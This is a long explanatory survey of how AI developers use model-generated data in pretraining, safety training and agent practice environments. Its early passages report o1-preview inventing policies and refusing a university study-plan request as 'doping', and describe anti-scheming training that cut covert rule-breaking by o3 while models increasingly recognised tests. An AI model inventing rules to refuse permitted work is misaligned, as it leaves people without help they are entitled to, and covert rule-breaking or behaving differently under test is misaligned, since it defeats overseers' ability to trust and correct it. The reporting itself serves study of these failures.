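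They also report strong generalisation to out-of-distribution requests, meaning kinds absent from training. This is plausible, because a written rule can cover cases that no example illustrates. A model that has learned the rule about helping people evade the police can apply it to a request written in a cipher that was absent from its safety training, as long as it can decode the message.

However, a jailbreak (a prompt meant to trick a model into breaking its rules) that was absent from training was not necessarily designed to defeat that training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had developed the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests against models without this training. Attackers could now look for weaknesses in the way o1 reasons. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines another source of failure, unsafe behaviour that the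 trained model retains from its base model.

OpenAI later applied the same approach to AI agents. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), it worked with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, to train a version of o3 on synthetic tasks with conflicting rules. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. However, the models' growing ability to recognise tests makes this result harder to interpret.

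The system card also describes a failure that this kind of training might encourage, since a model that has to recall its rules from memory can also produce rules that do not exist. In 91 of the 180 responses that GPT-4o flagged, o1-preview had invented a policy and withheld information to follow it. In an example from o1, a user asked for help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model recalled that universities warn against using AI to cheat, decided that helping would amount to "doping", and refused. OpenAI did not investigate whether deliberative alignment caused such mistakes.

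Saachi Jain, who led safety training at OpenAI and co-wrote the paper, described a further weakness at the launch of GPT-5. According to Coconote's transcript, she described asking o3 how to light a material used in fireworks. It complied fully when the question used neutral technical language, but refused when the user asked for the same information and stated the purpose. Jain said that earlier models tended either to comply fully or to refuse outright, even though the policy text for the o-series had included safe completions as a third option. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its safety training to focus on the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

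### A model as its own teacher

Deliberative alignment uses a model's judgement to train that model's behaviour. Alexander argues that this is not circular, because knowing a rule and following it are different abilities. A model that can do university-level mathematics can also understand a content policy and recognise an answer that breaks it, but it lacks the habit of checking before it answers. Training on its own careful judgements can supply that habit.

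Mowshowitz accepts this for the narrow task of following a stated policy, but thinks the method would be dangerous as a company's main way of making AI safe. If the policy is wrong, or the initial model has goals that its developers did not intend, a loop in which models judge models could entrench the fault. BlueDot Impact similarly argues that errors can compound when no human intervenes. OpenAI does use human experts to evaluate the finished model, which should catch faults that people can recognise.

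The disagreement is partly about how independent the judge is from the generator. A judge that makes random mistakes lets through scattered bad examples, but one that misreads the policy in the same way as the generator will approve that misreading every time, and generating more examples will only reinforce it.

The method is the clearest published case of o-series models learning from generated data about unusual situations. The models generated the reasoning and the answers, but OpenAI describes the requests only as prompts sorted by safety category and does not report that a model invented them. The example therefore shows how generated data can teach a model to respond to difficult requests that its developers already have, but it does not show a model working out which rare situations its successor will need to handle.

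### What OpenAI staff said about GPT-5

OpenAI made its most direct statement about one model training another at the GPT-5 launch on 7 August 2025. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who had earlier worked on Microsoft's Phi models, said the company had used o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" for GPT-5, meant to teach complex topics better than raw web text could. He said many in the industry saw synthetic data as a cheap way to get more data, whereas OpenAI's breakthrough was making the right kind, designed to teach. He said this foreshadowed a loop of self-improvement in which each generation of models helps produce the training data for the next.

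Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was more cautious in *Mark Chen* (2025), an interview with Matthew Berman published the same day. When Berman asked how OpenAI had dealt with the shortage of new public data, Chen said the company was still finding more public and licensed data and was also "exploring" synthetic data through a programme that Bubeck led. He said synthetic data helped to "improve coverage in areas that we really want to shine", and that code was one focus. Chen would not disclose how much of GPT-5's training data was synthetic but said the share was growing.

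Berman also asked Chen about the view that a model trained on an earlier model's output can be only marginally better than that model. Chen disagreed, saying that synthetic data could do more than broaden or deepen surface knowledge. He said that the research still had a long way to go, but that OpenAI had seen "enough signs of life" to use some of the data in GPT-5. He thought the techniques would work in any field, though some fields suited them better than others.

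These statements establish that OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-5 on data from an earlier model, since both men had direct knowledge and agree on this point. The company seems to have used the data in pre-training, because Chen later listed synthetic data among the advances "on the pre-training side", separately from reinforcement learning. If so, this use differed from deliberative alignment, which is part of post-training.

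The statements do not establish how much the data helped. Both came on the day of a product launch, and neither man described an experiment comparing GPT-5 with and without the curriculum. Other presenters gave scores for the finished model, such as 74.9% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, where o3 scored 69.1%. Chen attributed GPT-5 to advances in architecture, optimisation, reasoning and infrastructure, so the improvement over o3 cannot be attributed to synthetic data.

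When Chen spoke of "coverage", he was talking about subjects in which OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to do well. Filling out a subject such as programming might include its rare cases, but a developer could also generate a lot of ordinary code and leave out the unusual bugs. Neither man gave an example of a rare or unprecedented situation that o3 had produced. The o1 system card and the deliberative alignment paper also don't describe o1 or o3 generating rare scenarios for general training. It is reasonable to guess that the models did so, but OpenAI's statements do not confirm it.

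### The Orion reports

In August 2024, a year before the GPT-5 launch, the technology news site The Information reported a similar plan for an earlier pair of models in two articles about Strawberry, the OpenAI project that became o1. Citing a person with knowledge of the work, it reported that OpenAI was using the larger version of Strawberry to generate training data for Orion, its next flagship language model. It also reported that a smaller, distilled version might appear in ChatGPT that autumn.

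According to the reports, the generated data was meant to make up for the limited supply of text from the web and to reduce Orion's errors by providing more correct examples of complex reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that May that the company had enough data for its next model and had experimented with synthetic data. He did not say that the next model would be trained on synthetic data.

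Part of the account soon proved right when o1-preview reached ChatGPT in September. In February 2025, Altman identified Orion as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later that month. In its announcement, OpenAI said that new techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones had made GPT-4.5 easier to steer and better at natural conversation, but it did not name the smaller models. This supports the general claim that Orion learned from another model's output, but does not show whether that model was Strawberry or whether the data consisted of complex reasoning.

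Generated data is less likely to reduce errors about facts than errors in mathematics, because facts are harder to check. According to its system card, o1 gave false answers to 44% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. A model trained on text from such a generator would learn many false statements unless the text was separately checked against reliable sources.

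### Gwern's argument that o1 trained o3

In January 2025, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the main purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. Gwern had no inside access and presented this as an attempt to work out what OpenAI's staff believed.

According to this argument, a model that reasons at length, or makes many attempts, can match a far larger model that answers at once. But this takes a lot of compute for each question, and the gains from extra reasoning soon level off. Once o1 has found a correct solution, however, OpenAI can remove the dead ends and train o3 on the clean version. o3's first attempts are then better, so the same amount of search takes it further. Its solutions can in turn train the next model, much as AlphaZero improved.

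Gwern concluded from this that if a strong model is worth more for training other models than as a product, a company might keep it private, use most of its computing power to generate solutions, and sell only small, cheap models trained on those solutions. Outsiders might never see the models in between. Gwern also cautioned that this kind of training might produce one sudden jump in test scores, after which progress would return to its ordinary pace unless the skills transferred well to other fields.

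Another participant asked where correct feedback would come from in tasks without a reliable verifier, such as summarising a book or writing a proof in ordinary English. On these tasks, a model might think for a long time and produce something worse than its first guess. Several people suggested using a second model to judge each step. The questioner replied that training could not then take the first model beyond the judge's own knowledge, and that some outside feedback was still necessary.

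The objector also noted that o1 often reached the right answer to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, with a faulty proof. This suggested that OpenAI had not trained it on formally checked proofs. One reply was that strict checks can be counterproductive early in training. If only one attempt in 1,000 reaches the right answer, also requiring a perfect proof may leave nothing to train on. A developer could instead accept any route to the right answer at first and require sound reasoning later. That would explain how a model could become good at finding answers before proving them.

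Later disclosures support the general idea that one generation of models can prepare training data for the next, but they do not show that solutions from o1 trained o3. DeepSeek documented this practice in its own models that month, and Bubeck's account of o3 and GPT-5 then confirmed that OpenAI had used it too. OpenAI could have trained o3 mainly through reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which would have produced a similar rise in scores without any data from o1.

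The detail about removing dead ends is also doubtful. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues chose solutions with a lot of checking. If a student needs to learn to notice and correct mistakes, a solution with every mistake removed may teach it less.

The prediction about private models has held up less well for GPT-5. According to *LIVE* (2025), a transcript of the launch, OpenAI offered GPT-5 to free users from the first day. The company could still have used stronger internal models as teachers, but it did not reserve its new flagship for that purpose.

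The objection about feedback is weaker now, partly because of deliberative alignment, which OpenAI had published a month before the argument took place. This method trains a model on open-ended answers by having a judge compare them with a written policy. The policy is the outside standard that the objector asked for, although the judge can still misapply it. Many other tasks have no such document to check against, and OpenAI was still working on them more than a year later. According to a profile published with the launch transcript, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in March 2026 that the company was extending reinforcement learning beyond easily verified fields and towards longer tasks.

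## Rewritten and invented text in pretraining

OpenAI has not published a test of how much o3's synthetic curriculum added to GPT-5, but other researchers have published tests of generated text in pretraining, mostly on much smaller models. They train some models on web text, some on generated text and some on a mixture, then compare the results. Rewriting existing web pages has usually helped, as long as the model also trains on plenty of ordinary web text. Textbooks invented by a model have helped less consistently.

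### One web page, two recipes

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates rephrasing with a shop's page for an intercooler, a part that cools the air going into a turbocharged engine. The intercooler is for Porsche 911s built from 1978 to 1989. The page repeats its title several times and lists every model year. It also gives the part's cooling area, which is twice the original's and 35% more than any rival's, and explains that cooler air allows more boost pressure and so more power.

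The researchers gave this page to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and told it to rewrite the page as a full article in the style of Wikipedia. It produced three tidy paragraphs that keep the figures and drop the clutter. A second prompt turned the page into questions and answers, with some mistakes. One answer gives the original part's cooling area as "100% more" than the original part's. Another treats "bolts in stock location", which means the part fits where the old one did, as information about where to put the bolts.

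In the textbook recipe, the generator first takes keywords or themes from a page and drafts an outline for a ten-chapter book aimed at schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then writes each chapter from the outline alone, with exercises and answers. Given the intercooler page, it might plan a chapter on turbocharging and explain there that cool air is denser and carries more oxygen into the engine. The shop's page does not mention this, so the explanation would have to come from the generator's parameters. The chapter would probably omit the 35% figure.

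### The Phi models

Textbook-style pretraining grew out of TinyStories, a 2023 project in which OpenAI's models wrote simple children's stories around chosen keywords. Very small models trained on these stories could write fluent text. Later that year, Microsoft trained its first Phi model partly on generated programming textbooks and exercises, with topics and audiences varied to keep the material diverse. Phi-1.5 followed a few months later, and nearly all its training text apart from filtered code was generated by a model. Both Phi models had fewer than 2 billion parameters but outperformed some models up to ten times larger.

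The early Phi models were weak on factual knowledge, which the developers had not tried to teach. Later Phi models used more web text, and Phi-4, released in December 2024, also used rewritten web pages. Microsoft argued that generated text helped most with reasoning, especially in long training runs where more web text adds little. It acknowledged that such text has limited grounding in fact and can make a model more likely to invent things. Microsoft did not release the early datasets or prompts, so outsiders could not test which part of the method mattered.

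### A thousand models compared

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models to compare the recipes under the same conditions. The models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was unfiltered English from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct generated all the synthetic text, and the synthetic share of the training set was zero, one third, two thirds or 100%. The researchers measured each model's loss on unseen text from sources such as books, court opinions and film subtitles. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

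For models with 1 billion parameters, they fitted the law

L(D) = B / D^β + E

where L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. B and β describe how quickly more data reduces the loss, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Each mixture has its own values. The researchers fitted the curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and the predictions for 200 billion were off by only 0.41% on average. About 400 further models tested the best share of generated text more finely.

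| Generated text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style rewrites | No clear gain over web text | Large gain, similar at one third and two thirds | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | No clear gain over web text | Large gain, similar at one third and two thirds | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| Textbook chapters | Notably worse than web text | One third beats web text after about 20 billion tokens; two thirds does worse | Under 5% in small runs, rising with scale |

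At large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens. The difference in loss is much less dramatic, because the loss curve is nearly flat at that scale. Suppose that the loss floor E is 2.0, the data exponent β is 0.3 and a model's loss is 2.10. Five times as much data would shrink the part above E from 0.10 to about 0.06, which lowers the total loss by less than 2%. A recipe that achieves the same reduction without the extra data would be described as five times faster.

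It is not clear why the mixture works so well. Kang and colleagues counted words and found that every dataset lacked some that were common in the tests, which is a reason to combine sources. Rewritten text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text. Plain web text had the word frequencies closest to those of the tests but still did worse than the mixture, so similarity to the tests cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest a trade-off between the quality of rewritten text and the variety of the web. The textbook results, by contrast, partly resembled what theories of model collapse predict.

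Larger student models seemed to benefit less. In a separate set of runs with 50 billion tokens each, the researchers extrapolated from models of up to 3 billion parameters to much larger ones. As model size grew, the advantage of adding textbook chapters shrank, and a mix with two thirds rephrased text became slightly worse than a mix with one third.

### Why a bigger generator did not help

A larger model does not always write better training text. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same kind of web pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the results. The 8-billion-parameter generator produced better data than the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator did no better than the 8-billion one on question-and-answer rewrites and consistently worse on Wikipedia-style articles.

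A likely reason is that rephrasing needs little knowledge beyond the source. Once a generator can follow the instruction and keep the facts straight, more knowledge helps little, and a strong stylistic habit or less varied output can do harm. Kang and colleagues suggest similar causes but did not test them separately. Their student models also trained on only 5 billion tokens, so the experiment might have missed benefits that appear in longer runs.

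DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, also reports only marginal gains from generators above 3 billion parameters, and found that a generator's own quality did not predict the quality of its rewrites. Guha and colleagues similarly found that the best teacher in post-training was not the model with the best scores. Size may still matter when the generator has to supply the knowledge itself, as in OpenAI's account of o3 writing lessons for GPT-5.

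### BeyondWeb and the choice of baseline

DatologyAI's own rephrasing system, BeyondWeb, produced an even larger speed-up. It turns selected web pages into question-and-answer pairs, teaching material and other formats. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset, a 7.7-fold speed-up. After the full 180 billion tokens, the BeyondWeb model averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, 7.1 percentage points more than the RedPajama model.

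DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also favors rephrasing, because the company applied BeyondWeb to carefully selected high-quality pages, while RedPajama is lightly filtered. The figure of 7.7 therefore combines the effects of choosing better pages and rewriting them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Synth is a harder comparison because it also consists of rewritten high-quality pages. BeyondWeb was 2.7 times faster than a mixture of 40% Nemotron-Synth and 60% RedPajama.

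In some of the company's smaller experiments, simply summarising web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, an open collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories. This suggests that much of the benefit of textbook-style data comes from packing more information into each token. Having a model continue existing pages was little better than repeating them. Adding more conversational text, which makes up only 2.7% of web text, improved models' test results, but the benefit soon levelled off.

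### Counting the cost of rewriting

A speed-up measured in training tokens leaves out the computation needed to generate the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it. For a student with N parameters trained on D tokens, of which a share R are rewrites by a generator with N_r parameters, they estimate the total computation as

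C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

The first term is the compute used to train the student, and the second is the compute used to read the source pages and write the new versions. If the generator has 1.7 billion parameters and 32% of the tokens are rewrites, generation adds about 21% to the compute needed to train a student of the same size, but less than 2% for a student with 22 billion parameters. More rewriting is therefore practical when the student is larger.

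The researchers used web pages that SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, had rewritten as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and lists of frequently asked questions. These rewrites came from FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens that *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced after testing different prompts, generators and sources. As the computing budget grew, the share of rewrites that worked best for predicting general text rose from under 10% to 32%, close to Kang and colleagues' figure.

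A 22-billion-parameter student trained on that mixture had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for one trained on web text alone. It also beat SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text, using about a tenth of the training computation. A student can therefore surpass the model that generated its training data. The result also weakens the concern that rephrasing stops helping larger models, though 22 billion parameters is small by current standards.

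Some of the benefit came from the generator's own knowledge. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites rose to 100%, probably because SmolLM2 had trained on specialised material that the web sample lacked. To rule out the effect of such extra knowledge, Roberts and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each student and its generator were the same size and shared the same 5 billion tokens of web text. The generator learned the rewriting format from only 1,000 examples by a stronger model. Even so, adding its rewrites produced better students than repeating the original text any number of times. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the best share rose from 13% to 71% as the computing budget grew. Rewriting helped less when the researchers repeated the test with a better-filtered web dataset, whose original pages were of higher quality.

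### Facts that few documents state

If rewriting can help a language model learn more from a fixed set of documents, it may help with rare facts. A model may need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it reliably, but a specialist fact may appear on the web only once or twice. Training repeatedly on the same page is a poor substitute, because a model trained many times on the statement that A is B may still fail to answer a question that starts from B.

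Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested this with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a model list the people, places and ideas in each document. The model then writes a passage about how each pair and each group of three are related in the text. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 for every original one.

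The researchers trained Llama 3 8B further on these passages and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on repeated copies of the original documents lowered its accuracy, and ordinary rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph as the amount of text grew. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so Llama must have learned from the documents as well as from GPT-4's existing knowledge. Looking up the relevant passages for each question worked better still, raising the original Llama model's accuracy to 60.4%.

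Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a model of knowledge as a network of links. A book may connect A with B and B with C on different pages but never connect A with C. A student that only memorises stated links misses the third one, whereas a generator that reads the whole book can write it down. After t rounds of generation, the share of links the student knows is roughly

K(t) = p + C(1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

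Here p is the share of links that the source states directly, and C is the further share that the generator can work out by chaining them. These further links fall into groups, where μₖ is the size of group k and aₖ is the chance that one more round covers a given link in it. Progress gradually slows because the generator covers easy links before obscure ones. It stops at p + C, because generation in this model can only add what follows from the source.

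In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to study each document. The model proposes several methods, such as making a timeline, drawing analogies or quizzing itself, and then carries out each one in writing. The Meta researchers compared this approach with simpler ones by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words generated with each. They tested the trained models on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings.

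| Training or help given | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Repeating the documents | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No training, but the document in view | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well from memory as the original model did when given the right page. On the financial questions, which often require calculation or reasoning, it remained far behind. Active Reading texts seem to work better than other kinds of generated text because they are more varied. For a sample of 100 Wikipedia questions, the generated questions and answers contained slightly more of the required facts than the Active Reading texts did, but were much more similar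 to each other.

These gains shrink as the amount to learn grows. The documents behind the Wikipedia questions are only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers added 16 times as many documents, the model recalled far fewer of the tested facts until they raised the learning rate and mixed in more ordinary text. They then used all 6 million articles to generate 1 trillion tokens, and trained a model called WikiExpert on these and an equal amount of ordinary text, four times over. It scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 7.3% for the original model and 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 50 times larger. On Natural Questions, which asks about more common facts, it gained only two points and still scored well below the larger model.

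Researchers still disagree about which format is best. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared several methods on the documents Yang and colleagues had used, with up to 700 million generated tokens. A model learned more per token from generated questions and answers than from text produced with EntiGraph or Active Reading.

### Learning from related documents

EntiGraph relied on GPT-4, and Active Reading on a model that had already learned to follow instructions. A team from Apple and Stanford tried to do without either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, describe a method with three steps:

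1. Search the pretraining data for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program based on it.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Run this generator over the whole dataset, and pretrain a new model on the real and generated documents together.

The generator often changes the form and purpose of a text while keeping its subject. From a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and a promotional piece comparing the city with New York. The researchers interpret this as the generator inferring the concept c behind a document d₁ and then writing another document d₂ about it:

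P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and makes little use of such connections.

To measure the benefit, the team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. One model, trained on 20 passes through 10 billion tokens of real text, averaged 47.7% on a set of question-answering tests. Another, trained on 12.5 passes through the same text plus 75 billion generated tokens, scored 50.0%. A third, trained on 200 billion tokens of different real text, scored 53.2%. Generated text produced 42% of the improvement that new real text did. In a run five times longer, it produced 48%, but the gain was only 0.8 points.

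The comparison gives every student model the same number of training tokens but does not count the resources used to build the generator or produce its text. Even in the longer run, 8.7% of the generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones. Fresh human text was clearly better where it existed, so the method is for developers who have run out of it.

### What developers disclose

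The Chinese company Moonshot reports a similar comparison in *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a trillion-parameter model pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The company trained an early version of the model further on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested each result on SimpleQA. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8%. Ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9%, so most of the gain came from the first rewrite.

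For the final model, Moonshot rewrote each large collection of factual text at most twice. It split long documents into chunks, rewrote each chunk with the earlier ones as context, and checked that the meaning matched the original. It also turned mathematical documents into study notes. The company still considers it an open problem to extend rewriting to more subjects without introducing false statements.

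NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. The company had previously rewritten only its highest-quality web pages. This time it used five prompts to rewrite pages from the next quality level down, taken from 110 snapshots of the web, and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English. After training began, NVIDIA found that its quality filter had given high scores to some uninformative translations, including advertisements and everyday conversations. It removed about a tenth of the translated text before releasing the dataset.

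NVIDIA designed some of its data to cover combinations of ideas that seldom or never appear on the web. A method called InfiniByte creates new problems by adding a concept from mathematics, physics or chemistry to a programming-contest problem. One model picks the clearest and most challenging version, and another writes a solution. NVIDIA also built 4.3 million scientific questions with reasoning traces, partly to strengthen links between advanced topics that rarely appear together in web text. It sampled source passages evenly across subjects so that common ones would not dominate. The report on the model does not show separately how much either dataset improved the model's handling of unfamiliar problems.

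NVIDIA has released most of this data, and other developers now build on it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes an unusually precise list of the model's data sources. One set of generated question-and-answer pairs from NVIDIA, used twice, provides about 1 trillion tokens, or 4.3% of the total. Generated programs, code reviews and other synthetic code provide a similar amount, about a third of all the code.

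Most disclosures are less exact. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic data among the sources of the model's 8.2 trillion tokens and reports that the share of tool-use records and software-engineering data increased substantially. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion tokens come from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, which combine natural and generated text. NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3 models to write much of the generated part, so models from several companies are now trained partly on text from the same few generators.

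## Generated tasks and practice environments for AI agents

Rephrasing needs an existing document, but people seldom record the steps of the work that agents have to learn. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that real data of this kind is scarce. The developers therefore built a pipeline that produces a working environment from only the name of a field, such as flight booking.

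Even a good recording shows only one way to do a task. In a practice environment, an agent can try hundreds of ways and receive a score for each.

### One pipeline from start to finish

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes such a pipeline in detail. DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, most of them in real environments.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the task |
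|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Internet |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

Only for general tool use, about 5% of the total, did DeepSeek generate both the environments and the tasks. It made 1,827 of these environments, using an agent to build them as follows:

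1. The agent receives a category of task, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates suitable data, such as lists of hotels and restaurants, and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for the category, each a small function. The trip planner's tools include one that lists a city's hotels and one that looks up the weather on a given date.
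3. It writes a simple task, along with a solution and a verifier, which are both Python programs. The solution can use the tools and do logical calculations but cannot read the database directly. This ensures that an agent could solve the task with the tools alone.
4. It runs the solution and checks the result with the verifier. If the verifier rejects the result, the agent corrects one program or the other until they agree.
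5. It makes the task harder in steps, updating both programs each time and adding tools when the existing ones are not enough.
6. DeepSeek runs reinforcement learning on the tasks and discards any that the model fails in all of 100 attempts.

One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have at least 4.0 stars, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser if the hotel is cheaper.

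Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the database has ten cities, each with 20 hotels, 20 restaurants and 20 attractions. If a day's plan consists of a city, a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction, there are about 1.6 million possible plans for one day and 4 × 10^18 for three days. The verifier can check any one of them with a few dozen comparisons. Quite possibly no traveller has ever made this request, but the verifier can still check an answer exactly, because the database and the conditions determine which answers are correct.

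A model can set tasks that it usually fails to solve. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that DeepSeek used to build them solved 12% at the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62%. The model had an advantage when building the tasks because it developed each one together with its solution, starting from an easy version.

The last step of the pipeline removes impossible tasks, but it also removes some that are only very hard. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts and kept. Even if kept, it would teach the model little, because a group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1, would include a success only 15% of the time. The step also cannot catch a verifier that accepts bad answers, because such a verifier makes a task look solvable.

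### Obscure facts, real programs and simulated tools

For its search tasks, DeepSeek chose little-known subjects from web text. An agent researched each one and wrote a question and answer. Several differently configured agents then tried to answer the question, and another agent checked the results by searching. DeepSeek kept a question only if the original answer was right and all the others were wrong, which removed the easy ones. These tasks give the model being trained practice in finding rare facts, but not in handling rare situations.

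Developers can create software tasks from real faults. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub submit changes as pull requests, which often include a description of the problem, the new code and tests. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains how the Chinese company MiniMax turned these into training tasks for its M2 models. An agent writes instructions for building and running each program, reads the error messages and revises the instructions until they work. Getting programs to run is harder in languages such as Java and Rust than in Python, because they require more tools with compatible versions.

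MiniMax scores each kind of change differently. For a bug fix, the agent must make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. New features need new tests, since the old ones can't call code that didn't exist when they were written. For a change meant to speed up a program, MiniMax looks for tests that show a stable and significant difference in performance. It also inserts extra bugs into real programs, so some tasks combine a real environment with an invented fault.

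Many other tools are too slow or unreliable to use in training. The method in *K2-Horizon* starts with job information from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and real tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Live MCP servers were unstable and limited the number of requests, so the developers had a language model simulate the tools. It read each tool's documentation and the session history, checked the agent's request for missing or invented details, and made up a realistic reply. For longer conversations, another model played the user. The developers used the resulting records in mid-training, whereas DeepSeek used its environments for reinforcement learning.

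Moonshot's Kimi K2, a different model despite the similar name, also learned from simulated tools and users. A judge model compared the agent's attempts with written criteria, and Moonshot added real code execution for software tasks. A simulated tool is much easier to build than a working program, but its replies are only as accurate as the model that generates them. DeepSeek's trip planner avoids this problem because its tools always give consistent answers from a fixed database.

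### Transfer to unfamiliar tools and the live web

To test whether practice in its generated environments helped a model in other environments, DeepSeek took a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and trained it only on the generated general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use with environments and tools it had not seen in training. A model that had practised only searching and coding did not improve on these tests. This suggests that agents need practice in many kinds of environment, not just more tasks of the same kind.

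One of the three tests, Tau²-Bench, is a simulation in which a language model plays the customer. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 60 on it for a model trained only on simulated tool use, without dedicated reinforcement learning. A good score shows that skills carried over from one simulation to another, which is weaker evidence than success with real customers. MCP-Universe, another of DeepSeek's tests, is more demanding because it uses real MCP servers.

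In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training one agent with a local search engine and another on the live web, then testing both on the live web. The agents answer difficult questions through repeated web searches. To create the questions, the researchers had an agent explore a collection of documents and write questions with verifiers. They then built the local search engine by predicting what a student would search for and downloading the relevant web pages once.

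| Training | Accuracy on the live web | Search fees | Waiting time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | – | – |
| Live web | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Local simulation | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

The researchers therefore found no sim-to-real gap (a drop in performance when an agent moves from simulation to the real world). This is strong evidence for simulating a search engine, but the simulation was unusually close to reality because its pages came from the real web. A model that had to invent replies from a bank's computer system would have no such pages to draw on.

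The simulation did not need to copy every detail. Agents trained with a weaker local search engine did better on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one, apparently because they learned to keep searching. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on general web questions, science and finance in turn. Its average score kept rising as they added fields, partly because it improved on tests outside those fields. The average reached 49.3 across ten tests, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent.

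### Models that set their own problems

In the pipelines described so far, developers choose the categories or source material. Two research systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, go further by training a proposer to invent problems alongside a solver to attempt them. Both start from the same model.

Absolute Zero's problems each involve a short Python program, its input and its output. The solver sees two of these and has to work out the third. It earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and running the program settles which it is. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

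r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and r = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1

The proposer therefore earns most for problems that the solver can only just manage, and nothing for impossible or trivial ones.

R-Zero sets mathematics problems in words, so it cannot find the answers by running a program. Instead, the solver attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The solver earns a reward for matching that answer. If p is now the share of attempts that agree with it, the proposer earns

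r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

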